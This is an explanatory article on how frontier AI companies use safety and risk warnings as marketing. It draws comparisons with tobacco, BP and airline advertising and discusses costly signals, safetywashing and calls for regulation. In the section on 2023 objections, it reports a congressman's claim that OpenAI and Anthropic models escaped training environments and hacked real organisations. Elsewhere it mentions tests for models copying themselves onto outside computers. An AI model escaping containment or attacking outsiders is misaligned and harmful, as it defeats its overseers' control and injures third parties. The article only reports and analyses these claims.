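# Safety and ethics messaging as marketing in frontier AI companies

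## What it means to advertise safety by admitting harm

Safety messaging is what a company tells the public about the risks or ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and its own responsibility for them. It comes mainly from frontier AI companies, also called labs, which build models at or near the current limit of capability. Most firms' advertising avoids mentioning what might be wrong with the product, but executives at some labs say that AI could destroy jobs, arm terrorists or escape human control, and they present these warnings as a reason to trust their lab. For example, in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, opened a July advertising campaign by listing what people fear from AI, from lost jobs to weakened human connection, and said of the public's questions, "It's our job to address them."

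### The companies and their audiences

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviews 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It treats these three companies as the leaders. Their competitors include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers. The review shows that there is real research behind the three companies' safety messaging, but a count of papers can't show how a company would act when safety and revenue conflict, which is what most of the argument is about.

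OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI might bring benefits too large to picture, or equally large harm if "built or used incorrectly". OpenAI presented itself as the remedy, a research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. It had $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others, and no shareholders. The founders named no competitor, but Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known lab working towards human-level AI, in 2014. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described the aim as preventing "an AI superpower takeover".

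The word "safely" has since disappeared from that announcement. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reproduced the text on the day, says the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same line from OpenAI's website, where the line now stops at "possible". An editor may only have been tidying an awkward sentence, but a founding statement is easy to revise, and so is a poor guide to what a company will do later. OpenAI remained purely non-profit until 2019, when it said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and created a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit.

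Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues in 2020 and founded Anthropic with five other former employees in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not deserve to control such a powerful technology. Some of Nolan's sources also mentioned a personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to reporting quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, Altman accused the siblings of plotting a coup, though he remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

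Each founding story is also a criticism of an older lab, and people can later make the same criticism of the newer one. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, but by November 2026 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was telling Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

Labs address these messages to at least five audiences with different interests. OpenAI's founders were talking to recruits in 2015 when they hoped that their goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field". Anthropic's prospectus told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although any company selling shares has a legal motive to disclose every risk it can think of. Business buyers want a supplier whose model will not leak their data or embarrass them. Consumers see the films and posters,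 and lawmakers hear testimony and read policy proposals. A warning about extinction may attract a researcher who has worried about it for years but frighten someone choosing a chatbot.

### The own-the-harm strategy

In the own-the-harm strategy, a company admits the harms of its industry to present itself as the company best placed to prevent them. The first step is to name the harms, and labs can be very specific. In his 20,000-word 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei described runaway superintelligence, bioterrorism and authoritarian takeover. Despite its critical headline, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* granted that he described these dangers cogently.

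Then the company accepts responsibility. Anthropic points to its legal form: it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose that its directors must weigh. In July 2026 it also promised to publish what it was doing about the public's questions and to be clear about where it might fall short. Next, the company claims special competence. On the website for its campaign *There's hope in hard questions*, Anthropic says it "exists to answer the hardest questions about AI". Last, the company makes its rivals look careless, usually without naming them. In November 2026, Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Nasdaq stock exchange that a "safety-first" culture set Anthropic apart from other technology companies, implying that they put something else ahead of safety.

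A company can be responsible enough to admit a risk honestly and still have no idea how to control it, so the admission is not evidence of competence. The admission is also easier to make than it looks, because a lab nearly always names a harm of AI in general, and usually one that lies in the future. An executive who warns that AI could help someone build a weapon is not admitting to anything the company has done. The audience may well come away thinking about the industry's faults and the speaker's candour.

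Advertising safety by admitting harm can create problems for a company later. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* argued that when a company calls itself the better choice in a divisive industry, people will judge all its later advertising by that claim. ContentGrip's *Anthropic turns AI skepticism into brand strategy*, a marketing firm's blog post that was friendlier to the approach, made much the same point, saying that inconsistency becomes easier to criticise.

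### Why admitting a weakness can persuade

Advertising researchers call a message one-sided if it makes only favourable claims and two-sided if it also admits a weakness. They usually draw on attribution theory, the study of how people infer the causes of others' behaviour, to explain why admitting a weakness can make a message more persuasive. Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano, in *When transparency pays off* (2022), give the example of someone who praises a car. The listener takes the praise as a sign of the car's quality until he learns that the speaker is trying to sell it. He then discounts the praise, because the wish to sell explains it just as well. Volunteering a flaw does not obviously help the sale, so a seller who does so seems more honest, and the listener trusts his favourable claims somewhat more.

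Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising supports the account. Two-sided advertisements made the source more credible, provoked fewer objections, and improved attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy.

The effect of two-sided advertisements depends heavily on the audience. In three experiments, Hernandez and colleagues found that these advertisements raised purchase intentions, by seeming more credible, only among people who generally distrust advertising. More trusting people responded equally to one-sided and two-sided versions. The sceptics believed the two-sided version as much as the trusting people did. Carl Hovland and colleagues found a related pattern in 1949 with messages about the war against Japan. People who already agreed found a one-sided case more convincing, while opponents responded better to a two-sided one. If these patterns hold, a public that distrusts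 the AI industry is close to the ideal audience for an advertisement that begins by admitting doubts.

However, these experiments are only loosely comparable to a lab's warnings. A typical two-sided advertisement praises the qualities that matter most to buyers and admits a flaw in something less important. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone is admitting to the most serious harm a product could do. The experiments by Hernandez and colleagues also measured what people said they would buy, which is a different question from what they think a government should permit.

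The effect also does not fully carry over from products to public issues. On public issues, a speaker who raises an objection and answers it tends to persuade better than one who ignores it, but one who raises it without answering it persuades worse. Safety messaging is partly product advertising and partly argument about a public issue, so a campaign built on unanswered questions takes a risk that an ordinary product advertisement would not.

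Attribution theory also explains how an admission of harm can lose its credibility. The admission is credible because the seller seems to gain nothing by it. Once viewers come to believe that talking about AI's harms helps sell it, they can discount the admission just as they would discount praise.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The distinction between cheap talk and costly signals helps in judging whether an admission should persuade people, which is a separate question from whether it does. Cheap talk is a statement that an insincere company could make as easily as a sincere one, so it proves little. A costly signal is an action that is believable because an insincere company would lose too much by taking it.

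Suppose a company gains 10 in customers, recruits and goodwill if the public believes it is sincere. A safety advertisement costs 1, whether or not the company is sincere. If the public believes the advertisement, either kind of company makes a net gain of 9. Both therefore advertise, and viewers cannot tell from the advertisement whether a company is sincere.

Suppose a customer offers a contract on condition that the company drop a safeguard. Refusing gains either company 10, but a sincere company loses 6 by refusing and an insincere one loses 14. The sincere company loses less because its leaders did not want to do the work, and avoiding it makes up for part of the lost revenue. The insincere company's leaders get no such benefit. The sincere company therefore refuses and ends up 4 ahead, while the insincere one signs because refusing would leave it 4 behind.

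| Action | Sincere company | Insincere company | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a safety advertisement | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Nothing |
| Refuses the contract | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 | The company is sincere |
| Refuses, and gains 5 from the publicity | 10 − 6 + 5 = 9 | 10 − 14 + 5 = 1 | Nothing |

The refusal distinguishes the sincere company from the insincere one as long as the value of being believed lies between their two costs. But a refusal that wins customers costs less than it appears to. If the headlines bring in new business worth 5, the net costs fall to 1 and 9. Both are now below 10, the value of being believed, so the insincere company refuses as well. With these numbers, any side benefit above 4 is enough to stop the refusal from showing which company is sincere.

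Customers who arrive because they now trust the company are already counted in the 10, so the side benefit has to come from somewhere else, such as free publicity or buyers who dislike the other party to the contract. The relevant cost is the one the leaders expected when they decided. A company that refused because it expected a loss has still revealed something about itself, even if it then enjoyed a windfall.

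*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a signal can be sent without doing the thing it stands for. It also suggests that incentives may distort a signal's meaning over time. A practice that only careful labs once followed can become one that every lab adopts for show.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds:

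- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would hurt to break. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have, belongs here.
- Sunk costs fall at the outset, as when a developer builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future, as with a promise to submit to continuing verification.
- Reducible costs also fall at the outset, but the company may recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one example.

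In the full study, the CSET researchers looked at Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a comparable product. They counted the delay as an installment cost, a type of costly signal, and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur. The contrast amounted to a criticism of OpenAI, and one of the researchers, Helen Toner, sat on its board at the time.

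An outside observer can see that a lab turned down a contract but has to guess how much its leaders wanted it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments.

### Ethics washing, safetywashing, regulatory capture and criti-hype

Critics have several names for safety messaging that they do not believe, and each is a different accusation.

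Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to look responsible without a matching change in conduct. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2018 that companies take up ethics to escape regulation, because a voluntary code gives legislators a reason to delay legislation. In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that companies use ethics this way, but she also warned against "ethics bashing". Critics who dismiss all ethical argument as a front, because some of it is, can no longer explain what the companies are doing wrong.

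Safetywashing is ethics washing that uses the language of safety. In an early example, a start-up set out to train a model to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a subtler form, in which a developer improves a model's reasoning and advertises the result as better adherence to human values, when the main effect is a more capable model. A charge of safetywashing is easier to check than one of ethics washing. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposes that anyone who publishes a new safety test should report how closely its scores track general capability, and that developers should claim a safety gain only when safety has improved more than capability alone would explain. Few of the labs' broader claims about their own character can be tested this way.

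Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. A lab might support a licensing scheme whose paperwork it can easily handle but a start-up cannot. Support for regulation does not prove capture by itself, so each rule has to be examined for who would bear its costs. Even a rule that burdens small competitors can reduce a real danger.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises it as criticism "which both needs and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a seller's exaggerated claims but responds with fear instead of hope. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That prospect is alarming only if the software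 works as its manufacturers claimed, so the senator's criticism also endorsed the product.

Vinsel was writing about critics, but his idea applies more strongly when the seller also supplies the criticism. Vice made this point in an introduction to his work, saying that talk of technology that could ruin us all is what people tell you "when they're selling something". An executive who says that a model is dangerously powerful is also saying that it is powerful. But the charge of criti-hype depends on exaggeration. If the model can do what the executive fears, the warning is accurate even if it helps sell the model, so the charge has to be judged separately for each capability.

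### Three readings of the same message

People who study or complain about safety messaging mostly hold one of three views of it.

The sincere reading is that the labs' leaders mean what they say. They think that someone will build very powerful AI regardless, and that it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than not to have one there. Anthropic calls its version a "race to the top" and hopes to make labs compete on safety by succeeding commercially while building carefully. If this reading is right, the warnings should predate the commercial reasons for them, leaders should say the same thing in private and in public, and the company should sometimes lose money for the sake of safety when no one is watching. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI fits this reading. So does the fact that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, although a sceptic can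 answer that a new firm competing with OpenAI needed some way to be different.

Some critics think AI companies warn about their products because it is good for business. Fudan University analysts see Anthropic's defence work, cybersecurity positioning and policy advocacy as parts of a single strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The computer scientist Newport makes an angrier criticism in *Dear AI Companies*. In June 2026, he asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He calls this style of publicity "doom trolling" and argues that if the labs believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are spreading anxiety for their shareholders' benefit.

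The dilemma leaves out Anthropic's stated position that stopping alone would hand the frontier to someone worse. Newport parodies this argument in his line about less cautious carmakers. The two sides disagree on the factual question of whether a careful lab at the frontier pulls the others towards its standards or makes them hurry. The Ford comparison does little to settle this, since no one thinks that a rival's burning truck could destroy Ford's customers as well. If the warnings are self-serving, they should be most prominent where they attract money or favourable rules, focus more on distant harms than on present ones that might bring a lawsuit, and soften once they begin to hurt the company's interests.

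On the counterproductive reading, the warnings backfire, whatever their motive, by turning the public against AI and the companies that issue them. If this is right, people who have heard the warnings should be less trusting than similar people who have not, and labs that stay cheerful should have an advantage. Dario Amodei answered this view in August 2026, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but did not think that he or other AI leaders had been the main cause. He blamed a distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. He said an upbeat campaign would not repair it: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." Amodei has an obvious interest in playing down his own role. But polls that only show distrust cannot prove him wrong, because they do not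 separate the effect of the warnings from other reasons people dislike the industry.

These readings are more compatible than the disagreement among their proponents suggests. One concerns what leaders believe, another who benefits, and the third how public opinion changes, so a single message can be sincere, profitable and damaging. It can also attract researchers and corporate customers while alarming voters. This combination could arise without anyone planning it. If several labs speak sincerely and the market rewards some of them, the labs that grow large will be those whose convictions happened to be profitable.

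A lab can believe its warnings and also use them as marketing. Telling whether it believes them or is making them up requires evidence about particular decisions, such as whether it describes the danger to a senator the same way it does to a customer, and whether it keeps a safety promise after a competitor has dropped one.

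## How tobacco, alcohol, oil and airline companies used the same approach

Tobacco, alcohol and oil companies advertised their concern about the harms of their industries long before AI companies did, and researchers have measured how some of the tobacco and oil campaigns affected beliefs, prices and sales. Airlines mostly kept danger out of their advertising. None of these cases exactly matches the AI companies' strategy of openly acknowledging the harm their products could do. For example, a cigarette company that tells teenagers not to smoke admits much less than an AI executive who talks about the risk of extinction.

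### Tobacco

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, ran a national television campaign that told teenagers "Think. Don't Smoke". The advertisements showed role models explaining why they had decided against smoking. The company took some responsibility for teenage smoking this way without mentioning the addiction and long-term health effects that make smoking a problem.

In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation launched an independent campaign called "truth". The foundation was created by the 1998 settlement in which tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Its advertisements showed rebellious teenagers confronting the tobacco industry. In the most effective one, "Body Bags", the teenagers accused the industry of marketing a product that killed 1,200 people a day.

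The foundation commissioned telephone surveys of 6,897 people aged 12 to 24 just before the launch and 10,692 people later that year. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), a report for the foundation, found that 75% of those aged 12 to 17 could recall a "truth" advertisement and 66% could recall one from Philip Morris. Teenagers liked "truth" about equally whether or not they smoked, but the Philip Morris advertisements appealed least to smokers and those open to smoking.

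Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002) compared teenagers' exposure to the same two campaigns with their attitudes to tobacco in the journal article *Getting to the truth*. Teenagers who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco beliefs. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not, and they were more likely to be open to smoking. The researchers called the company's campaign counterproductive.

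One reason for caution is that the foundation was evaluating its own campaign against a competitor's, and its president, Cheryl Healton, was one of the researchers. Another is that surveys that rely on memory can't easily separate cause from effect, because a teenager who is curious about cigarettes may pay more attention to advertisements about them.

*Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) used television ratings from 75 media markets, rather than teenagers' memories, to estimate how often the average teenager in each market had seen the industry's advertisements. It combined these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002 and adjusted for tobacco policies and other antismoking advertising. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, two federal health institutes and the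 Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded the study.

The tobacco industry's advertisements for teenagers had little relation to what teenagers believed, intended or did. But among students in grades 10 and 12, each additional viewing of its advertisements for parents was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days. If 20 in 100 students smoked, that increase in the odds would bring the number to about 22. An unmeasured difference between the markets could explain the result, but the result does not depend on anyone's memory of the advertisements.

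A later study, *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009), followed the same young people over time and found less harm from the youth campaign than the 2002 article had suggested. Those who recalled "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to intend to smoke soon, but no more likely to start. Those who recalled "truth" were less likely to start. The evidence suggests that the Philip Morris campaign failed to prevent smoking and may have made it slightly more attractive.

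Television advertising against smoking could work, so the medium was not to blame. One study reviewed by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, attributed about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the "truth" campaign. That is roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

Philip Morris may have wanted its youth smoking prevention campaigns to improve its image, which they could do even if they failed to reduce smoking. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025) draws on earlier research into industry documents, which describe the campaigns mainly as public relations. The companies measured media coverage and their corporate image, but never checked whether fewer teenagers smoked. *Big Surprise*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, cites findings that young people who had seen the advertisements felt more favourable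 towards the industry. The group opposes the industry, but its reading is consistent with what the companies chose to measure.

### Alcohol

Many alcohol advertisements include the phrase "drink responsibly". Companies that use it acknowledge that drinking can do harm but place the responsibility on the drinker, whereas a lab that uses the own-the-harm strategy claims the responsibility for itself.

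### Oil

BP came closer to what AI companies do now by raising a doubt about its whole industry and offering itself as the answer. From 2000 to 2008 it advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum", with a green and yellow sun for a logo. One early television advertisement included the question "Is it possible to drive a car and still have a clean environment?", and the narrator answered, "We think so." By 2008 a third of people in one survey thought of BP as a green brand, and respondents ranked it the greenest of the large oil companies, although Greenpeace and others had called the campaign greenwashing from the start.

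In April 2010 an explosion sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico. A national commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors. BP later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

The spill let economists test what the advertising had been worth. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) compared BP petrol stations with stations in postal areas that had no BP station, before and after the spill. It used prices from 5,526 stations and sales from 4,997. The sales figures covered only drivers who paid with a fleet card, such as professional drivers and council employees.

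Customers did punish BP. In May 2010 its prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to other stations, about 18% of a typical retail margin. Over the five months of the spill, prices fell by an average of 1.1 cents, and fleet sales were down 4.2%. Prices recovered after BP capped the well, but sales stayed low to the end of the year.

Barrage and colleagues then asked whether BP lost less in places where it had advertised more. A simple comparison could mislead, because BP might have advertised most where people already liked it. They therefore used elections to find differences in advertising that had nothing to do with local feelings about BP. Political advertisements crowd out commercial ones, and the law fixes election dates years ahead. Cities that held more elections for mayor, governor and senator between 2000 and 2008 therefore had less "Beyond Petroleum" advertising.

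Prices fell less where people had seen more of the campaign. An extra $3.6 million of advertising in a market reduced the price fall by 1.44 cents a gallon, roughly the whole average loss. That is more than twice the $1.64 million that the average market received over the entire campaign. The protection was stronger in areas with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental groups, where one might have expected people to feel most deceived.

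BP also lost about 6% of its share of stations in areas with little advertising, probably because some owners switched to other brands, but had no detectable loss in areas with a lot of advertising. The researchers treat this as only suggestive because they could not account for everything BP and its competitors did after the spill. They found no effect of past advertising on fleet sales, perhaps because fleet drivers differ from other customers or because BP's lower prices kept sales up where its reputation suffered most.

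Marketing writers have warned Anthropic that a company which claims to be better than its industry will be judged more harshly when it makes a mistake. Barrage and colleagues considered the same possibility for BP, but found the opposite when they looked at prices. Their explanation is that the campaign persuaded people to see the spill as bad luck. Eric Chyn, one of the three researchers, said in the American Economic Association's *Beyond reproach* (2020) that there was "evidence of a protective effect". If advertising protects a company after an accident, the company has less reason to spend money on preventing one. The researchers therefore prefer fines and pollution taxes to relying on customers to punish a broken promise.

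### Airlines

In the Fortune article *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) uses airlines as an example of how a risky industry should advertise. Citing the historian Richard Popp, she writes that carriers in the 1930s already had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements. Pan Am ignored the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino writes that the whole industry then gave up the word "safe" for good.

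Older sources support part of this. Time's *Transport Low Level*, written when trains were the airlines' main competitor, describes a custom that no airline should call another's route risky, because a frightened customer might take the train. American Airlines broke the custom by telling the public that it was safer and more comfortable. The head of United replied with a large advertisement in the *Chicago Tribune* disputing American's facts.

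According to Linshi (2015), in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, airline advertisements in the 1920s and 1930s often mentioned safety because the airlines had to persuade people to try an unproven form of travel. *Why safety isn't safe*, a Fly the Branded Skies blog post on the history of airline advertising, describes airlines promoting their safety records into the 1940s. In 1942 the marketing professor John Frederick reported surveys in which fear kept more people from flying than cost did.

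Popp's article *Commercial pacification* describes how advertisers tried to calm the fear of flying from the 1920s to the 1970s. Advertisers thought of the fear as feminine and as a sign of an immature mind. According to *Rick Popp on Airline Advertising, Fear of Flight*, a summary from his university, UWM, the campaigns were sometimes "not so subtly" trying to reassure people. An advertiser could easily keep mountains out of the picture and still write about safety in the text below.

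Pacific Air Lines came closest among airlines to the own-the-harm strategy. In 1967 it hired the comedian Stan Freberg to write a full-page newspaper advertisement, which opened by addressing readers with sweaty palms. It told them that "most people are scared witless of flying" and that the pilot wondered at every take-off whether "this is it". The chief executive defended the campaign to Time as "basically honest". Within days the airline's vice-president of marketing and its director of advertising lost their jobs. Fly the Branded Skies reports that Pacific merged with two other carriers for reasons that had little to do with advertising, contrary to the common claim that the advertisement bankrupted it.

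Gioino's evidence doesn't fully support her account of Lockerbie. She cites the aviation security expert Glen Winn, who told Linshi that Pan Am had advertised itself as the safest and most secure airline, and that others have since been "really careful how they say what they say". Winn is describing careful wording, which doesn't show that airlines gave up a word. Airlines were also cautious before the bombing. In The Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989), a trade article from the months after Lockerbie, a spokesman for the airlines' trade association said it was "historically" unusual for a carrier to talk about safety on its own.

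Airlines continued to raise the subject of safety afterwards. In 1991 the head of American Airlines said that his company was ready to compete on safety and had already sketched a commercial. USAir advertised new safety measures after several crashes in the 1990s. Kiwi International, a discount carrier, boasted of its "perfect safety record" after a crash at a similar airline, and regulators later shut Kiwi down for safety violations. Airlines have historically had a strong habit of avoiding the subject in their marketing, and most of the exceptions were airlines under suspicion.

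Pan Am collapsed in December 1991. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* mentions a travel agent who said many of her clients were reluctant to fly with it because of Lockerbie. They might have felt the same if Pan Am had never advertised its security, and no one appears to have separated the effect of the bombing from that of the advertising, as the economists did for BP.

In 1989, airline publicists gave The Holmes Report practical reasons for not talking about safety. They said that repeated reassurance makes passengers wonder why they need it, and that a single crash destroys the claim's credibility. "What you do about safety is you do it; you don't talk about it," said a spokesman for American Airlines, which preferred to praise its mechanics and let readers draw the conclusion. El Al, the Israeli airline, had visible guards and asked passengers to arrive two hours before an international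 flight. Passengers could see these precautions and put up with the inconvenience, so the checks themselves signaled that the airline took security seriously.

The economist Ian Savage gives a different explanation. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, models a passenger choosing between a safer, dearer airline and a riskier, cheaper one. The passenger should choose the safer airline if

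harm from a crash > (difference in fare) ÷ (difference in the chance of a crash),

with the harm expressed in money. Suppose the safer ticket costs $10 more and lowers the chance of a crash by one in a million. Then anyone who values avoiding a crash at more than $10 million should pay the extra. Passengers differ in how much they would pay, so in theory one airline could profit by specialising in safety.

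Accidents are so rare that similar airlines have statistically indistinguishable records. Passengers would not notice extra safety, so they would not pay for it. Savage also describes a fear that an airline could exploit this ignorance by cutting safety for a while and still presenting itself as no worse than the rest. On his account, airlines avoid competing on safety partly because they could not prove their claims, even to passengers who were happy to hear about safety.

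### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The BP study contradicts the airline publicists on what happens to a company that advertises its virtue and then has a disaster. The BP evidence is better because it comes from prices at thousands of stations rather than from professional lore. But BP had advertised a general concern for the environment, not a promise that its wells would never leak, and the spill did not injure drivers at its gas stations. Pan Am, by contrast, had advertised safety, which then failed, and its customers would be at risk if it failed again.

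An AI company could face either situation. If a criminal used its model to attack a hospital, most of its customers would be in the same position as drivers who bought BP's fuel, and years of safety messaging might lead them to blame bad luck. If the model harmed its own users after the company had promised them it was safe, the airline case would be the better guide. A lab that describes its careful culture in general terms therefore takes a smaller commercial risk than one that makes a specific promise, but it also gives the public less to hold it to.

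The case for copying the airlines' silence is weaker than Gioino suggests. Airlines shared an interest in not frightening people, and modern flying became so safe that calm advertisements give passengers a fair idea of the risk. In 1929 there was one death for every million passenger miles, and Fly the Branded Skies puts the more recent rate at about one for every two billion. AI has no comparable safety record. If its dangers are as serious as some lab leaders think, soothing advertisements would mislead the public, even if they sold more subscriptions.

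Tobacco is the case least similar to AI. Cigarettes were already killing people when Philip Morris ran its "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign for teenagers, and the industry had spent decades hiding what it knew. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that a federal judge ruled against the companies in 2006 and ordered them to publish corrections about disease, addiction and the design of cigarettes. The first appeared in newspapers and on prime-time television in November 2017. AI companies, by contrast, mostly warn about harms that have not happened yet, and some of their staff had these fears before there was a product to sell, as OpenAI's founding announcement shows.

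An early and sincere fear can still turn into advertising that does little for safety. Researchers could judge Philip Morris's campaign by the number of teenagers who smoked, which the company had not bothered to do, but there is no such number for a catastrophe that has not happened.

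## AI executives who ask for regulation or a slowdown

The value of a request for regulation as evidence of a company's sincerity depends on whom the law would have burdened. Asking for regulation seems riskier for a company than advertising its responsibility, because a law would bind it whether or not it was sincere. But an executive can ask for a law without expecting it to pass, and some laws hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself.

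### The warnings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

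Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. According to the news report *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*, the statement was kept to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories. It mentioned no rule, so signing it did not commit them to anything.

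Altman's licence was a more definite proposal. OpenAI would have been one of the first companies to need one, and could easily have afforded it. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $1 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. Altman told the senators that the rules should spare small companies and open-source developers, which is why he wanted a threshold. But the threshold would have protected a start-up only until it tried to build a model as capable as OpenAI's best. As a share of revenue, the licence would have cost OpenAI more than firms that stayed far behind it, but probably less than firms trying to catch up.

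### Objections and replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in October 2023 of attempting regulatory capture. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said the same month that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Both critics had interests of their own. Meta gave its models away, which a licensing scheme might have stopped, and Ng invested in AI start-ups.

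The usual reply is that many people who signed the extinction statement had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google that same month to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were university professors. Their signatures are good evidence that marketing departments did not invent the fear, but much weaker evidence about why a chief executive repeated it or whether licences were the right response.

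Other critics said that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already doing. A *Nature* editorial made this argument in June 2023, and so did the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender in *Scientific American*. An essay in Undark suggested that AI companies may raise the alarm themselves partly because they give up far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the immediate harms of their products. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial with a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Both arguments can be right, because a danger may deserve attention even if a company finds it convenient to talk about.

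Hanna and Bender also objected that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do, which is the charge of criti-hype. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a US congressman's statement from August 2026, cites recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. Hacking is far less serious than extinction, but the danger of models escaping and attacking outsiders can no longer be dismissed as a marketing invention.

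### Do extinction warnings distract people?

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

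Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with opening lines, and a fourth group read none. The first group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

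The table gives the average difference between people who read about existential threats and people who read no headlines.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
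| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the scale's range. The headlines did not reliably make people less worried about anything else. After the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance, only the two figures in the first row and the 0.18 in the second remained statistically significant.

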